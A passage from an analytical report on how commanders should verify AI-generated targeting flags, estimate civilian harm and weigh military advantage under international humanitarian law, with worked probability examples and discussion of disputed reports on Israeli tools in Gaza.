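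A change in the base rate also affects calibration, the match between a tool's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a city where 2 per cent of buildings are in military use, a score of 87 might mean an 87 per cent chance that a building is one of them. In a city where the share is 0.5 per cent and the buildings otherwise look the same, that score would mean a chance of about 62 per cent.

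None of the writers discussed above sets a percentage, but their standards could lead to different decisions in this example. A rule of "more likely than not" would permit an attack on a 65 per cent flag, and if commanders attacked every such building, about a third of the strikes would hit civilian ones. Haque's minimum would be hard to meet at 65 per cent, and "near certainty" might rule out an attack even at 95 per cent. The duty to verify applies under all of these standards, so a commander who can get a better look at the building this afternoon should do so before deciding whether to attack.

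### What a second source adds

Suppose a drone crew then watches each flagged building. The crew reports signs of military use at 80 per cent of the true targets and 8 per cent of the false ones, so a positive report is ten times as likely for a true target as for a false one. The crew confirms 144 of the 180 true targets and about eight of the 98 false ones, so about 95 per cent of the confirmed flags are right.

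| | 200 buildings in military use | 50 buildings in military use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military buildings flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Civilian buildings flagged | 98 | about 100 |
| Flags that are right | 65 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Flags that are right after the drone crew confirms them | about 95 per cent | about 82 per cent |

The crew's failure to confirm a flag is also evidence, because it lowers the chance that the building is military. In the city with 200 military buildings, the crew would leave 126 flags unconfirmed, and only 29 per cent of those would be right. If the crew reports only its confirmations, the commander may go on treating an unconfirmed building as 65 per cent likely to be military when the chance has fallen to 29 per cent.

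These gains depend on the second source making different mistakes from the tool. Suppose the second source is an analyst who looks up each building in the same old database that the tool used. If the database still lists a barracks that became a school five years ago, the tool and the analyst will both be wrong. The analyst agrees with every flag, so the figure stays at 65 per cent, however many colleagues consult the same database.

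Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose 60 of the 98 false flags came from old database entries that the drone crew can see on its screens and accepts. The crew judges the other 38 buildings by eye. It would now confirm 144 true targets and about 63 false ones, so only about 70 per cent of the confirmed flags would be right.

In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. None of the military or intelligence databases that staff used to check the target had the embassy's correct location, so consulting more of them would not have revealed the mistake.

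### Precautions before a flag reaches the commander

A commander's staff can check a flag, but many of the decisions that determine its reliability come earlier. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into stages:

1. deciding which classes of people or objects are lawful targets;
2. choosing a method for sorting individual cases, such as human analysts alone or analysts with software;
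3. choosing the features that mark out a target;
4. sorting the cases, after which a person accepts or rejects each result;
5. identifying and locating the target for the attack.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo careful work at another. Planners might establish beyond reasonable dispute that a factory is a military objective, then order the pilots to fly so high that they cannot tell it from the civilian factories nearby. Software can add to this risk by separating the classification of a target from the attack. A soldier who recognises an enemy by his uniform also knows where he is, but a tool may nominate a person from data, and someone else must find that person later.

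The choice of features needs particular attention because some features are the legal reason for an attack, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, while others are proxies that only tend to accompany that reason. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. Where fighters wear no uniform, a tool may combine many weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone or address, which are also common among people fleeing a war. For a building, the proxies might be guards, aerials and vehicles arriving at night, all of which a hospital could have.

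Someone must also decide how many of these features are enough for a flag. Wolf imagines a strict setting at which 99 per cent of flags are right but the tool misses half the real targets. A looser setting finds more targets but also flags more civilians. Choosing the setting therefore means deciding how much risk to impose on civilians, and an engineer may have made that choice months before the commander sees a score.

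Wolf considers a precaution **feasible** when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets, but does not equate this with the proportionality test. Suppose a software change would halve the share of flags that are wrong but cause some delay. If two flags in ten are wrong, the benefit is large and the change may be obligatory, but if one in 100 is wrong, the benefit is much smaller and the delay may outweigh it. A tool with one wrong flag in 100 is far better than the one in the example above, which wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian buildings but is wrong in 35 per cent of its flags.

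A verification delay that seems too long for a single strike may be well worth accepting across a fast campaign like the one against Iran in 2026, because the number of errors it prevents grows with the number of attacks. If one flag in 100 is wrong, halving the error rate prevents strikes on five unlawful targets in every 1,000 attacks.

An armed force cannot judge any of this without knowing how often the tool is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring the error rate as itself a precaution. The operator who reviews the flags usually cannot measure it, and cannot choose the features, correct biased training data, repair the software or set the length of a shift. The developers, the senior command and the state are responsible for those precautions.

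The operator can still run a plausibility test by looking at the proposed target and some of the data and asking whether the target seems right. Wolf expects the test's value to depend on time, training, working hours and how understandable the system is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can weaken it further. The operator can also apply a feature that the tool did not use. This is probably the better check when the feature is informative, because it works like the independent second source in the example.

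Safeguards that the operator does not control can also disappear. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the US Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms for limiting civilian harm. A commander who used to depend on such people must get the same information another way or rely less on the tool.

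### Checking a nominated building

The staff should first check where each input came from and how old it is. For the building in the opening example, they might find a satellite image from yesterday, an intercepted call from last week and a database entry from 2019. The nomination may carry today's date even if most of the evidence is years old. If nobody can produce the inputs, the nomination is only a lead, and the staff must look for evidence themselves.

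They should then trace each report to the original observation. Three reports that repeat one informant count as one source. Different kinds of intelligence tend to fail in different ways. A photograph cannot show what is happening inside a building, and an intercepted call reveals only what the speaker believes or wants others to believe. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (2025) argues that decision-makers should understand intelligence analysis to comply better with international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict.

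Someone on the staff should also write down what would show the nomination to be wrong and then look for it, because people tend to look for facts that fit what they already think. If the building might be a clinic, they could watch for ambulances, patients and daytime visitors. On 29 August 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State attacker. The officer who approved the strike had heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" about the vehicle. The US Air Force's inspector general later named confirmation bias as one of the causes.

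The final check is how recently anyone has observed the target. Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that objects with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and phone towers, can stop being military objectives when circumstances change. A barracks is less likely to change status than a house where officers have been meeting. The staff should look at the house again shortly before the attack, even if the commander approved it as a target last week.

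Whoever reports the result to the commander has to make its uncertainty clear. US intelligence analysts can use "likely" for a probability as low as 55 per cent, but a commander who hears that a building is "likely" a command post may assume a much higher one. "About two in three, before anyone has looked at the building" is longer but harder to misunderstand.

Some of these checks will be impossible when troops are under fire, and no force has enough drones and analysts to watch everything, so the commander may have to act on the information available. But a strike on a building that has supposedly been a command post for weeks can often wait a day, and a commander who skips the checks should be able to explain why waiting was not feasible.

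### Disputed accounts of review in Gaza

Accounts conflict on how much checking takes place when Israel uses AI tools in Gaza. The Israeli military and lawyers who defend its practice say the tools are used early in a target's development, to gather intelligence, and that analysts later corroborate what the tools suggest. By their account, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers examine proposed targets in a "Target Room", and only a commander can decide to attack. The commander is supposed to start from the sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications, and then apply professional judgement. The military and its defenders say these checks are the same as they would be without AI.

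Critics doubt that this happens in practice. Wolf cites a *+972 Magazine* report that operators of a system called Lavender checked only that a person was male before adding the name to a target list. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf uses the report only as an illustration. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that tools that speed up targeting encourage people to rely on unverified outputs, and that reports from Gaza support this. They think a system such as Lavender could pass a formal legal review and still contribute to unlawful attacks because of how people use it.

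The two accounts are partly compatible. A force could have a careful procedure, follow it for senior commanders and important buildings, and cut it short for low-ranking suspects. A written procedure shows what reviewers should do, but not how long they spent on each target or what they looked at.

Internal records could be better evidence of how good the review was, especially records of the time spent per target, the sources consulted and the share of nominations that reviewers rejected. A high rejection rate would not prove that the review was good, since reviewers can reject real targets. But a very low one would suggest a poor review if the tool is often wrong. In the example, if reviewers rejected only ten of the 278 flagged buildings, at least 88 of the remaining 268 would be civilian.

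## Estimating civilian damage from an unexplained output

Once the staff have good evidence that the building is a command post, they need to forecast how many civilians an attack would harm. An analyst can do this by hand with established methods. A commander using an opaque tool should know roughly how those methods work, because any forecast depends on much the same assumptions, whether or not the tool displays them.

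### How staff build an estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method in detail. Some of it may be out of date, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2026) syllabus for the analysts' five-day training course cites a July 2024 version. The American method has a similar purpose to the French one, which the French doctrine centre CICDE (2014) presents as a "decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

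The American calculation starts with the collateral effects radius, the distance beyond which the risk to civilians is below a set level. The radius allows for the weapon's blast and fragments, and for bombs that miss. If 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aiming point, and 90 per cent of targets lie within 8 metres of their recorded position, the combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

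An analyst draws this radius around the target and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst repeats the check at up to five levels, each with a more specific weapon or a safer way of using it. Level 1 uses a single large radius that covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory. At level 4, most bombs have to explode below ground or inside the target building, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.

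A low estimate still leaves some risk, because the threshold at levels 1 to 3 is a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open.

The analyst calculates a number of casualties only at level 5, mainly when civilian objects remain inside the radius or the target itself also has a civilian use. For each affected building, the formula is:

casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per unit of floor area × casualty factor

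The number of people comes from regional tables, by building type and time of day, unless the staff have better information. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, its fuse and how close the building is to the explosion.

Suppose a two-storey house near the command post measures 50 feet by 40, so it has 4,000 square feet of floor. A quarter of it lies within the radius, and the table assumes six people per 1,000 square feet at night. With a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate is six casualties. If the house were further away and the factor were 0.25, the estimate would be 1.5. If the factor were still 1.0 but displaced families had moved in, raising the occupancy to 15 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate would be 15.

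Anyone can check this arithmetic, and the floor area is visible from the air. The number of people inside is much harder to know, and any error in it directly affects the result.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things that the estimate does not cover:

- secondary explosions, such as ammunition or fuel blowing up at the target;
- pedestrians, passing cars and other people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty;
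- weapons that malfunction, and delivery errors that nobody knows about in advance;
- unusual ground, such as flat open terrain, where the true radius can be much larger than the one in the tables.

These omissions can matter a great deal. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. Planners had not expected civilian deaths, but the explosives at the site blew up and devastated the surrounding area. The Dutch government later estimated that about 70 people had died, including civilians.

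The American method requires separate analyses of some indirect dangers, such as toxic plumes and flooding, but the casualty formula does not cover harm to people in the months after an ordinary strike. An ICRC report on explosive weapons discusses lifelong disability, psychological distress, and the loss of homes and essential services, none of which would change the figure of six casualties for the house.

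The Joint Chiefs call damage estimates "perishable" and require analysts to warn the commander of the extra risk when they have no images less than 90 days old. The Joint Chiefs also say nobody should ever present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count".

Other features of the method raise the estimate. For example, it rounds the radii up, and its population tables use standard maximum densities for each type of activity. Nobody can therefore tell from the method alone whether its estimates are too high or too low overall.

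### Where machine learning supplies the inputs

Planners can use the American method with or without an automated tool. Older software mostly follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same figure. Machine learning can now supply some of the inputs. A program might sort buildings in satellite images into homes and warehouses, count people in drone video, or use phone signals to estimate how many residents remain in an area.

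Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists assessing expected civilian harm among the military uses of AI that most directly affect civilians. It also cites reports that US forces in the 2026 campaign against Iran used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help select munitions. The choice of munition also affects the estimate of civilian harm, because it determines the damage radius.

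In the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel describes a tool that could in theory keep updating its estimate as the target moves or new objects appear in the blast area. This would help with the problem of estimates going out of date, provided the tool could detect the changes that matter. He points out that when a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from the data does not prove that they are absent. A program trained on the number of people that drones have seen outside a house will learn to predict how many people are visible, and will miss a family in the cellar.

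How well the staff can check an estimate depends on which part of the calculation is opaque. If a neural network supplies only the number of residents, the staff can replace that number with their own and redo the rest by hand. If the network goes straight from images to a casualty figure, they cannot correct its assumptions, but they can still change the inputs to see how the forecast responds. If the forecast stays at four casualties when they double the size of the bomb or change the time from noon to midnight, the tool probably fails to account for something important.

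### How accurate the estimates are

No public study seems to compare estimates of civilian harm for a large number of strikes with the harm investigators later found. The Pentagon says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how large the errors are or whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

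The comparison would help commanders as well as civilians. Defense Daily also quotes an argument that improving the model could give commanders more freedom to act where concern about casualties is unfounded, and that recalibration could correct estimates that are systematically too low.

The Joint Chiefs report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If that is right, a better damage formula would not have prevented most of them.

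Official casualty records may also be a poor standard for judging the estimates. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. Their work covered part of one campaign and tested no forecasts. But if an armed force checked its forecasts against records like the coalition's, it could easily mistake bad forecasts for good ones.

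### What "expected" means

Suppose the planners choose a larger bomb for the command post, and the tool's forecast rises from three civilian deaths to four. The force has records of 100 earlier strikes with the same kind of bomb, in similar neighbourhoods, for which the tool also forecast four deaths. Then families fleeing the fighting take shelter in the area. The second column below shows how 100 strikes would turn out in the new conditions.

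| | Before families took shelter | After families took shelter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes with no civilian deaths | 30 | 20 |
| Strikes with 4 deaths | 50 | 40 |
| Strikes with 10 deaths | 15 | 25 |
| Strikes with 40 deaths | 5 | 15 |
| Average deaths per strike | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Tool's forecast | 4 | 4 |

Whether the tool's forecast is right depends on what "expected" means, which the treaty does not define. It could mean the most likely amount of harm, the average, or the range that a commander could reasonably foresee.

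If it means **the most likely figure**, the tool is right in both columns, because four deaths is the most common result before and after the families arrive. But this reading leaves out every other result. A commander could attack 100 times in the new conditions, expecting four deaths each time, and kill 1,010 civilians instead of 400. The 15 worst strikes would account for 600 of those deaths, yet the most likely figure would still be four.

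**The average** gives each possible result a weight equal to its probability, so rare disasters count. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the bomb will set off an ammunition store under the building and kill 400 people. The most likely figure is still four, but the average rises by about four deaths. But an average can hide how bad the worst case is. A 5 per cent chance of killing 100 people has the same average as the certainty of killing five, though many people would not regard the two as morally equal.

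If "expected" refers to **the reasonably foreseeable range**, the commander has to consider everything from no deaths to 40. This range includes the worst case but gives no single figure to compare with the military advantage. A commander who always used the top figure could hardly attack anything in a city. Using the top figure would also be hard to reconcile with Henderson and Reece's view that an expectation is more than a possibility.

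The most likely figure seems the weakest of these readings. Under the Galić test, a reasonably well-informed person could hardly look at the second column and expect no more than four deaths. It would be more reasonable to use the average as the main figure and state separately how likely the worst results are.

The risk also grows with the number of strikes. If 5 per cent of strikes each kill 40 people, the chance of at least one such strike in ten is about 40 per cent. If the share is 15 per cent, the chance is about 80 per cent. A commander planning ten similar attacks therefore has good reason to foresee such a strike, even though it is unlikely in any one attack.

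The staff may also be able to find out in advance which strikes would kill the most people. Suppose 40 people die only when a crowded shelter stands next to the target, and a drone crew can always recognise one. If the crew sees a shelter, the commander should expect about 40 deaths. If it does not, the commander should expect about 4.8, the average for the other 85 strikes. The overall average of 10.1 is a fair estimate only if the crew has not looked for a shelter, and the duty to take feasible precautions may require it to look.

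### Foreseeable indirect effects

Suppose the bomb would also cut a power line to a clinic, where three patients depend on electrical equipment and the generator has no fuel. The tool's forecast of four covers only people near the explosion, not these patients, who may die within hours.

The proportionality rule does not mention indirect harm, but most lawyers would count these deaths if the staff could foresee them. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual gives a similar example, in which an attack on a power plant would be expected to kill civilians very soon afterwards at a connected hospital. The manual includes such harm but excludes remote harm, such as the loss of jobs when an attack destroys a tank factory.

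States that endorse the 2022 Political Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas also commit to take account of direct and indirect effects that they can reasonably foresee. This is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. Article 36's *Baseline Study* (2026) lists the declaration's operational commitments and surveys how states are carrying them out.

Effects that are foreseeable but slow are more disputed. If an attack destroys a water pumping station in a crowded district, disease is likely to follow, even though nobody can say who will fall ill or when. Lawyers who stress foreseeability would count some of this harm, while the manual's wording about deaths "very soon" afterwards could support excluding much of it. The case for counting it is stronger if disease has already followed such an attack in the same city.

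The commander can deal with indirect effects without knowing how the tool works. The staff need to find out which kinds of harm the forecast covers and estimate the rest separately. In the example, they could add three expected deaths among the clinic's patients, or choose an aiming point that spares the line. If nobody can say whether the tool counts such harm, it is safer to assume it does not.

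### Calibration and undercounting

A tool that forecasts numbers is calibrated if its forecasts match the results on average. Before the families arrived, the tool forecast four deaths when the average was 5.5, so its forecasts were about 27 per cent too low. The staff could use the record to correct for this by multiplying each forecast of four by 1.375, and the tool would still be useful.

The same correction would fail after the families arrived, because it would still give 5.5 deaths when the true average had risen to 10.1. The software and its forecast would be unchanged, so nothing on the screen would alert the commander. The only warning might be a patrol's report that people are sleeping in the school.

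Calibration matters for ranges too. Suppose the tool also gives a 90 per cent chance of ten deaths or fewer. Before the families arrived, 95 of the 100 strikes were within that limit, so the tool slightly overstated the risk of more than ten deaths. After they arrived, only 85 would be, so the tool would understate that risk.

A calibrated tool can still be of little use. A program that forecast 5.5 deaths for every strike would have been perfectly calibrated in the original conditions, but it could not have helped the commander choose a safer bomb or hour. The record should therefore also show whether strikes with high forecasts killed more people than strikes with low ones.

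One hundred strikes are too few to measure rare results precisely. If five of them were disasters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. A change would also take time to notice from new results alone. Even if families moved in and 15 per cent of strikes now killed 40 people, there would be a one in five chance of seeing no such strike among the next ten. On average, ten strikes would kill 46 more civilians than expected from the old record. A commander who hears that families have moved in should therefore stop relying on the record without waiting for new strikes to show that it is out of date.

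All of this assumes complete records, and records are often incomplete. Suppose nobody visited the 30 sites in the first column where the force recorded no deaths, and a clerk entered a zero for each because no complaint had arrived. The average for the 70 investigated strikes is about 7.9 deaths. If the 30 unvisited sites were similar, the true average for all 100 would also be about 7.9, instead of 5.5.

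Investigators can miss deaths even at the sites they examine, especially if they rely on aerial video and the dead are under rubble. If they found only half the deaths in every strike, the true averages would be 11 before the families arrived and about 20 afterwards. A new tool trained on these records would repeat the undercount in its forecasts, and it would still score well when tested against the same records.

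To avoid this, the force needs to record how it looked for deaths and mark uninvestigated strikes as unknown. It should also include later deaths in hospital and reports from outside the military. If it cannot investigate every strike, it could investigate a random sample, which would give a better estimate of the average than looking only at strikes that attract complaints.

### Reports on Israeli tools in Gaza

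Reporting on Gaza, much of it disputed, suggests how these problems can arise in practice. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel uses there, some of which use AI. It concludes that the tools increase the risk of civilian harm because they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The four are the Gospel, which nominates buildings and other structures as targets; Lavender, which rates people for suspected links to armed groups; Where's Daddy?, which sends an alert when a suspect enters a particular place, often the family home; and a system that uses phone data to monitor evacuations.

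The phone data are most relevant to estimates of civilian damage. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, reported in April 2024 that the army had used a program to estimate how many people were in a house. According to its sources, the program started with the usual number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that seemed to have left. If half had gone, a house that normally held ten people would count as holding five. The sources said that the army did not watch the houses to check these numbers, though it had done so in earlier operations.

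*The New York Times* gave a similar account in December 2024. It reported that officers had often used a crude statistical model that relied mainly on phone use in the wider neighbourhood rather than close surveillance of the building. It also reported that the military had routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. If so, the military would have had little chance of finding out whether the model was accurate.

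A method like this can miscount the people in individual houses even when the neighbourhood total is correct. If half the residents leave and the rest crowd into a few houses, some houses will be empty and others will hold 20 or 30 people. The program would still count five in each house that used to hold ten.

The total can be wrong too. Suppose 1,000 phones were active in a neighbourhood before the war and 400 are active now. The program might estimate that 60 per cent of the residents have left. If many phones are off because of power cuts, perhaps only 30 per cent have left. The program would then count four people in a house that once held ten, when such houses now hold seven on average.

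Lavender's reported error rate concerns how often it wrongly marked people as militants, not how many civilians a strike would harm. Six Israeli intelligence officers told *+972* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army approved its wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked.

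This figure does not measure the accuracy of the forecasts of civilian deaths, but wrong markings affect those forecasts, because each wrongly marked man is a civilian whom the forecast leaves out. The 10 per cent figure may not have held throughout the war. The sources said that results depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and people's behaviour changed as they fled their homes.

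As for the Gospel, *+972* reported in November 2023 that the army kept files on most potential targets in Gaza, including homes, with the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Officers would then have had a forecast, but not necessarily an accurate one. The number could be far too high or far too low if nobody had updated the file since the evacuation.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. They say they do not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, and describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They also say their procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, and that they do not attack when the harm would be excessive. The IDF acknowledged to *The New York Times* that their rules changed after the attacks of 7 October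 2023, but said their methods remained lawful.

Many of the important facts are unconfirmed. Nobody outside the Israeli military has published a test of Lavender, and the sample behind the 10 per cent figure is not public. The accounts of the phone model depend heavily on anonymous officers, who may have seen only part of the process. It is also unclear how often officers replaced the model's figure with direct observation. The IDF could settle some of this by publishing the forecasts for a random sample of strikes and what investigators later found at each site.

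### Acting without a usable record

If the tool is new or families have just moved into the area, the commander will have no record that applies. The staff can then **use an older method** alongside the tool. They can put their own estimate of the number of people into the formula for the house and see whether the result is close to four. As with a second source on the target, this check is useful only if the two forecasts do not share data, such as a prewar population table.

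The staff can also use the high end of their estimated range. Suppose they have seen bedding and cooking fires at the house and estimate that it holds between ten and 30 people. If the attack would be lawful even with 30 people inside, the commander does not need an exact number. If it would be lawful with ten but not with 30, someone has to find out more before it goes ahead. The staff should base the high end on what they have observed, since the tool's own margin of error is no more reliable than its forecast. They don't have to allow for every possibility, such as a crowd in a cellar when there is no sign of one.

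Gathering more information is often the best course. A few hours of drone video may show how many people go into the house in the evening, and aid organisations may know where displaced families are staying. The ICRC recommends that tools allow users to check an output against another source. It also considers that relying on a single output to make a legal assessment is unlikely to meet the duty to assess the information available from all sources.

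The commander can also make the result depend less on the forecast. A smaller bomb, or one fused to explode inside the command post, may keep the neighbouring house outside the danger area. The number of people in the house then matters much less, although a bomb that misses could still kill them.

Finally, the commander can wait. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. But during a delay the target may move, more families may arrive, or the commander's own troops may be put in danger. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot use time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method of attack. If the commander cannot wait and nobody can see into the house, the remaining options are to plan for the high figure or call off the strike.

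## Estimating military advantage, weighing it and recording the reasons

The commander now has an estimate of how many civilians would die in an attack on a building that is probably a command post. Whether destroying the building is worth those deaths also depends on the military advantage. Software is less help in judging that advantage because it depends on the commander's own plans.

### What counts as an advantage

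According to the ICRC's report of the Quebec meeting, the experts agreed that a "concrete" advantage must be real, definable and quantifiable, which rules out hope or speculation. One expert thought a commander should have some evidence that the attack will achieve its intended effect. Other lawyers add that the people who plan and carry out an attack must be able to state the advantage clearly. A commander who knows only that the tool rated the target highly cannot state the advantage.

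The advantage does not have to be large. A small gain can justify an attack that will only break some windows, but an attack that will probably kill civilians may need a significant one.

The experts disagreed about the word "direct". One suggested that the advantage should follow from the attack in a single causal step. Several others rejected this as too mechanical and thought it enough that the attack itself brings about the advantage, without depending on outside causes. Suppose the command post directs artillery. Destroying it would, in one step, stop the guns from receiving orders. The commander may also hope that a nearby enemy unit will retreat once the guns are silent, and that the town will then fall. Each extra step can fail, so the fall of the town is a much weaker reason for the strike.

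Some states have explained what they think a commander must believe. Australia and New Zealand require a "bona fide expectation" that the attack will contribute to its objective in a relevant and proportionate way. Canada's wording, "honest and reasonable expectation", makes explicit that the expectation must be reasonable as well as sincere. The US law of war manual gives examples of suitable goals, such as denying the enemy the use of an object, making the attacking force safer or diverting the enemy's resources. Under any of these statements, the commander has to know what the attack is meant to contribute to.

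### One strike or the attack as a whole

Ten states, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, rather than of its isolated parts. The usual example comes from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. The raids brought little advantage individually but a great deal together, as a deception.

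The Quebec experts thought "the attack as a whole" had to be an operation with defined limits. Some warned against counting the value of winning the war, because that would seem to outweigh almost any number of civilian deaths. The prosecution in the Galić case asked the judges to look at each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so at least for the shelling of a football tournament.

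The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court refers to the "overall" military advantage in its definition of the war crime of disproportionate attack. Some lawyers think this word permits a wider view of the advantage, but the ICRC said at the drafting conference that it could not change existing law.

One suggestion from the Quebec meeting was to measure the advantage of the specific attack in light of the whole operation. Suppose the enemy has five command posts and the plan is to destroy all of them in one night. Losing one would be a nuisance to the enemy, but losing all five might paralyse it. The commander can take this combined effect into account, but should not credit the whole gain to every strike. A commander who weighs the five strikes together should also add up their expected civilian deaths, which at 5.5 per strike come to 27.5.

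### Why a priority score is not an advantage

Suppose the tool also gives the building a priority of 9.4 out of 10. On Monday, a friendly brigade is preparing to cross a river within range of the guns that the post directs. By Thursday, the brigade has crossed and the guns have moved away. If the tool has data only about the building, its score will be 9.4 on both days, although striking the building on Thursday would bring much less advantage.

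The score does not show which mission the strike would serve, how it would help or how long the effect would last. The Quebec experts agreed that the same attack can bring different advantages depending on the operational plan, both sides' strategies and the commander's intent. Some of this information may be only in the commander's head or in a document that nobody has given the tool.

The tool's score may only rank targets, in which case a target that scores 9.4 is not necessarily twice as important as one that scores 4.7. Dividing the score by the expected deaths would then produce a meaningless ratio, however precise it looked.

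Priority scores are more informative when the mission is fixed. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that some AI systems already rate the military significance of threats in the air and on the ground, and cites the Aegis naval combat system, which can rank incoming threats. The crew of a ship under attack knows what the ranking is for, since the mission is to stop whatever will hit the ship first. A building in a city has a less obvious connection to a mission, so staff can use its score to decide what to examine first, but they still have to estimate the military advantage of attacking it themselves.

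### Stating the advantage

A commander can state the advantage by naming the mission, the effect sought, the chance of achieving it and what the enemy can replace. In the invented example, the statement might look like this:

- The mission is to get a brigade across the river at dawn.
- The strike should stop the post from directing artillery fire at the crossing.
- If the building is the post, there is an 80 per cent chance that its staff are inside tonight, and if they are, a 90 per cent chance that the bomb will put them out of action.
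- The enemy has a reserve post that could take over in about six hours.

If the building is certainly the post, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If the commander is 95 per cent confident that it is the post, the chance falls to 68 per cent, and at 65 per cent confidence it falls to 47 per cent.

Lawyers have supported this kind of discounting. Prosecutors in the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina argued that the advantage depends on the target's value and on the likelihood of destroying or neutralising it. The Quebec experts considered a strike with a 50 per cent chance of finding an enemy commander in the building. Some thought this possibility would increase the advantage, but by less than his confirmed presence. There was also support for a minimum probability, so that a huge gain with almost no chance of happening would not count.

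The last item in the statement is easy to forget. If the crossing takes four hours, six hours without directed fire should be enough, but if the reserve post can take over in 20 minutes, the strike will achieve very little. The staff may be able to estimate the takeover time from how quickly the enemy recovered after earlier strikes, which is better evidence than the rank of the officers in the building.

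The commander should also consider whether the strike could harm his or her own side militarily. In counterinsurgency, for example, killing civilians can make local people less willing to share information about the enemy. A higher commander may know more about such effects, and about strategic gains, than the officer considering the strike. The officer can ask about a supposed strategic gain instead of assuming it exists.

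### When the building may be something else

The estimate of 5.5 deaths, the average in strike records from before the displaced families arrived, assumes that the building is a command post. Suppose it might instead be an apartment block, where the bomb would kill 60 civilians and bring no military gain. The expected number of deaths then depends heavily on how sure the staff are that it is a command post. The table uses the two confidence levels from the verification example, 65 per cent for a flag alone and 95 per cent after a drone crew has confirmed the flag.

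| | 95 per cent confident | 65 per cent confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths from strikes on real posts | 0.95 × 5.5 = 5.2 | 0.65 × 5.5 = 3.6 |
| Expected deaths from strikes on apartment blocks | 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 | 0.35 × 60 = 21.0 |
| Total expected deaths per strike | 8.2 | 24.6 |
| Share of deaths caused by misidentification | 36 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Command posts hit in 100 strikes | 95 | 65 |
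| Civilian deaths per command post hit | about 9 | about 38 |

The tool's forecast would be four deaths in both columns. Even at 95 per cent confidence, more than a third of the expected deaths come from misidentification, which is unlikely. Below about 92 per cent confidence, misidentification accounts for more than half of them.

This can change how the staff should use their time. At 65 per cent confidence, finding a weapon that halves the harm around a real command post would reduce expected deaths per strike by about 1.8. Attacking only buildings that the drone crew has confirmed would reduce them by about 16.

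The 60 deaths are also an estimate, so the staff have to ask what else the building could be. If the only realistic alternative is an empty warehouse, a mistake would waste a bomb but might kill nobody inside. If the alternative is a shelter, a mistake could kill hundreds. A confidence score gives the commander no way to tell these situations apart.

### Where the risk of a mistake belongs

It is debatable whether the 3.0 deaths from misidentification belong in the proportionality assessment. One view is that they belong only in verification, because the proportionality rule covers only incidental harm and people in a misidentified apartment block are inside the object the commander is attacking. On this view, the duty to verify and the rules on doubt deal with that danger, and once the commander has reasonably concluded that the building is a military objective, the figure to weigh is 5.5.

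In practice, this view stops a commander from using a target's value to excuse a weak identification. At 65 per cent confidence, a building has about a one in three chance of being people's homes, and skipping the checks on it is unacceptable even if someone might argue that an enemy general is worth 24.6 expected deaths.

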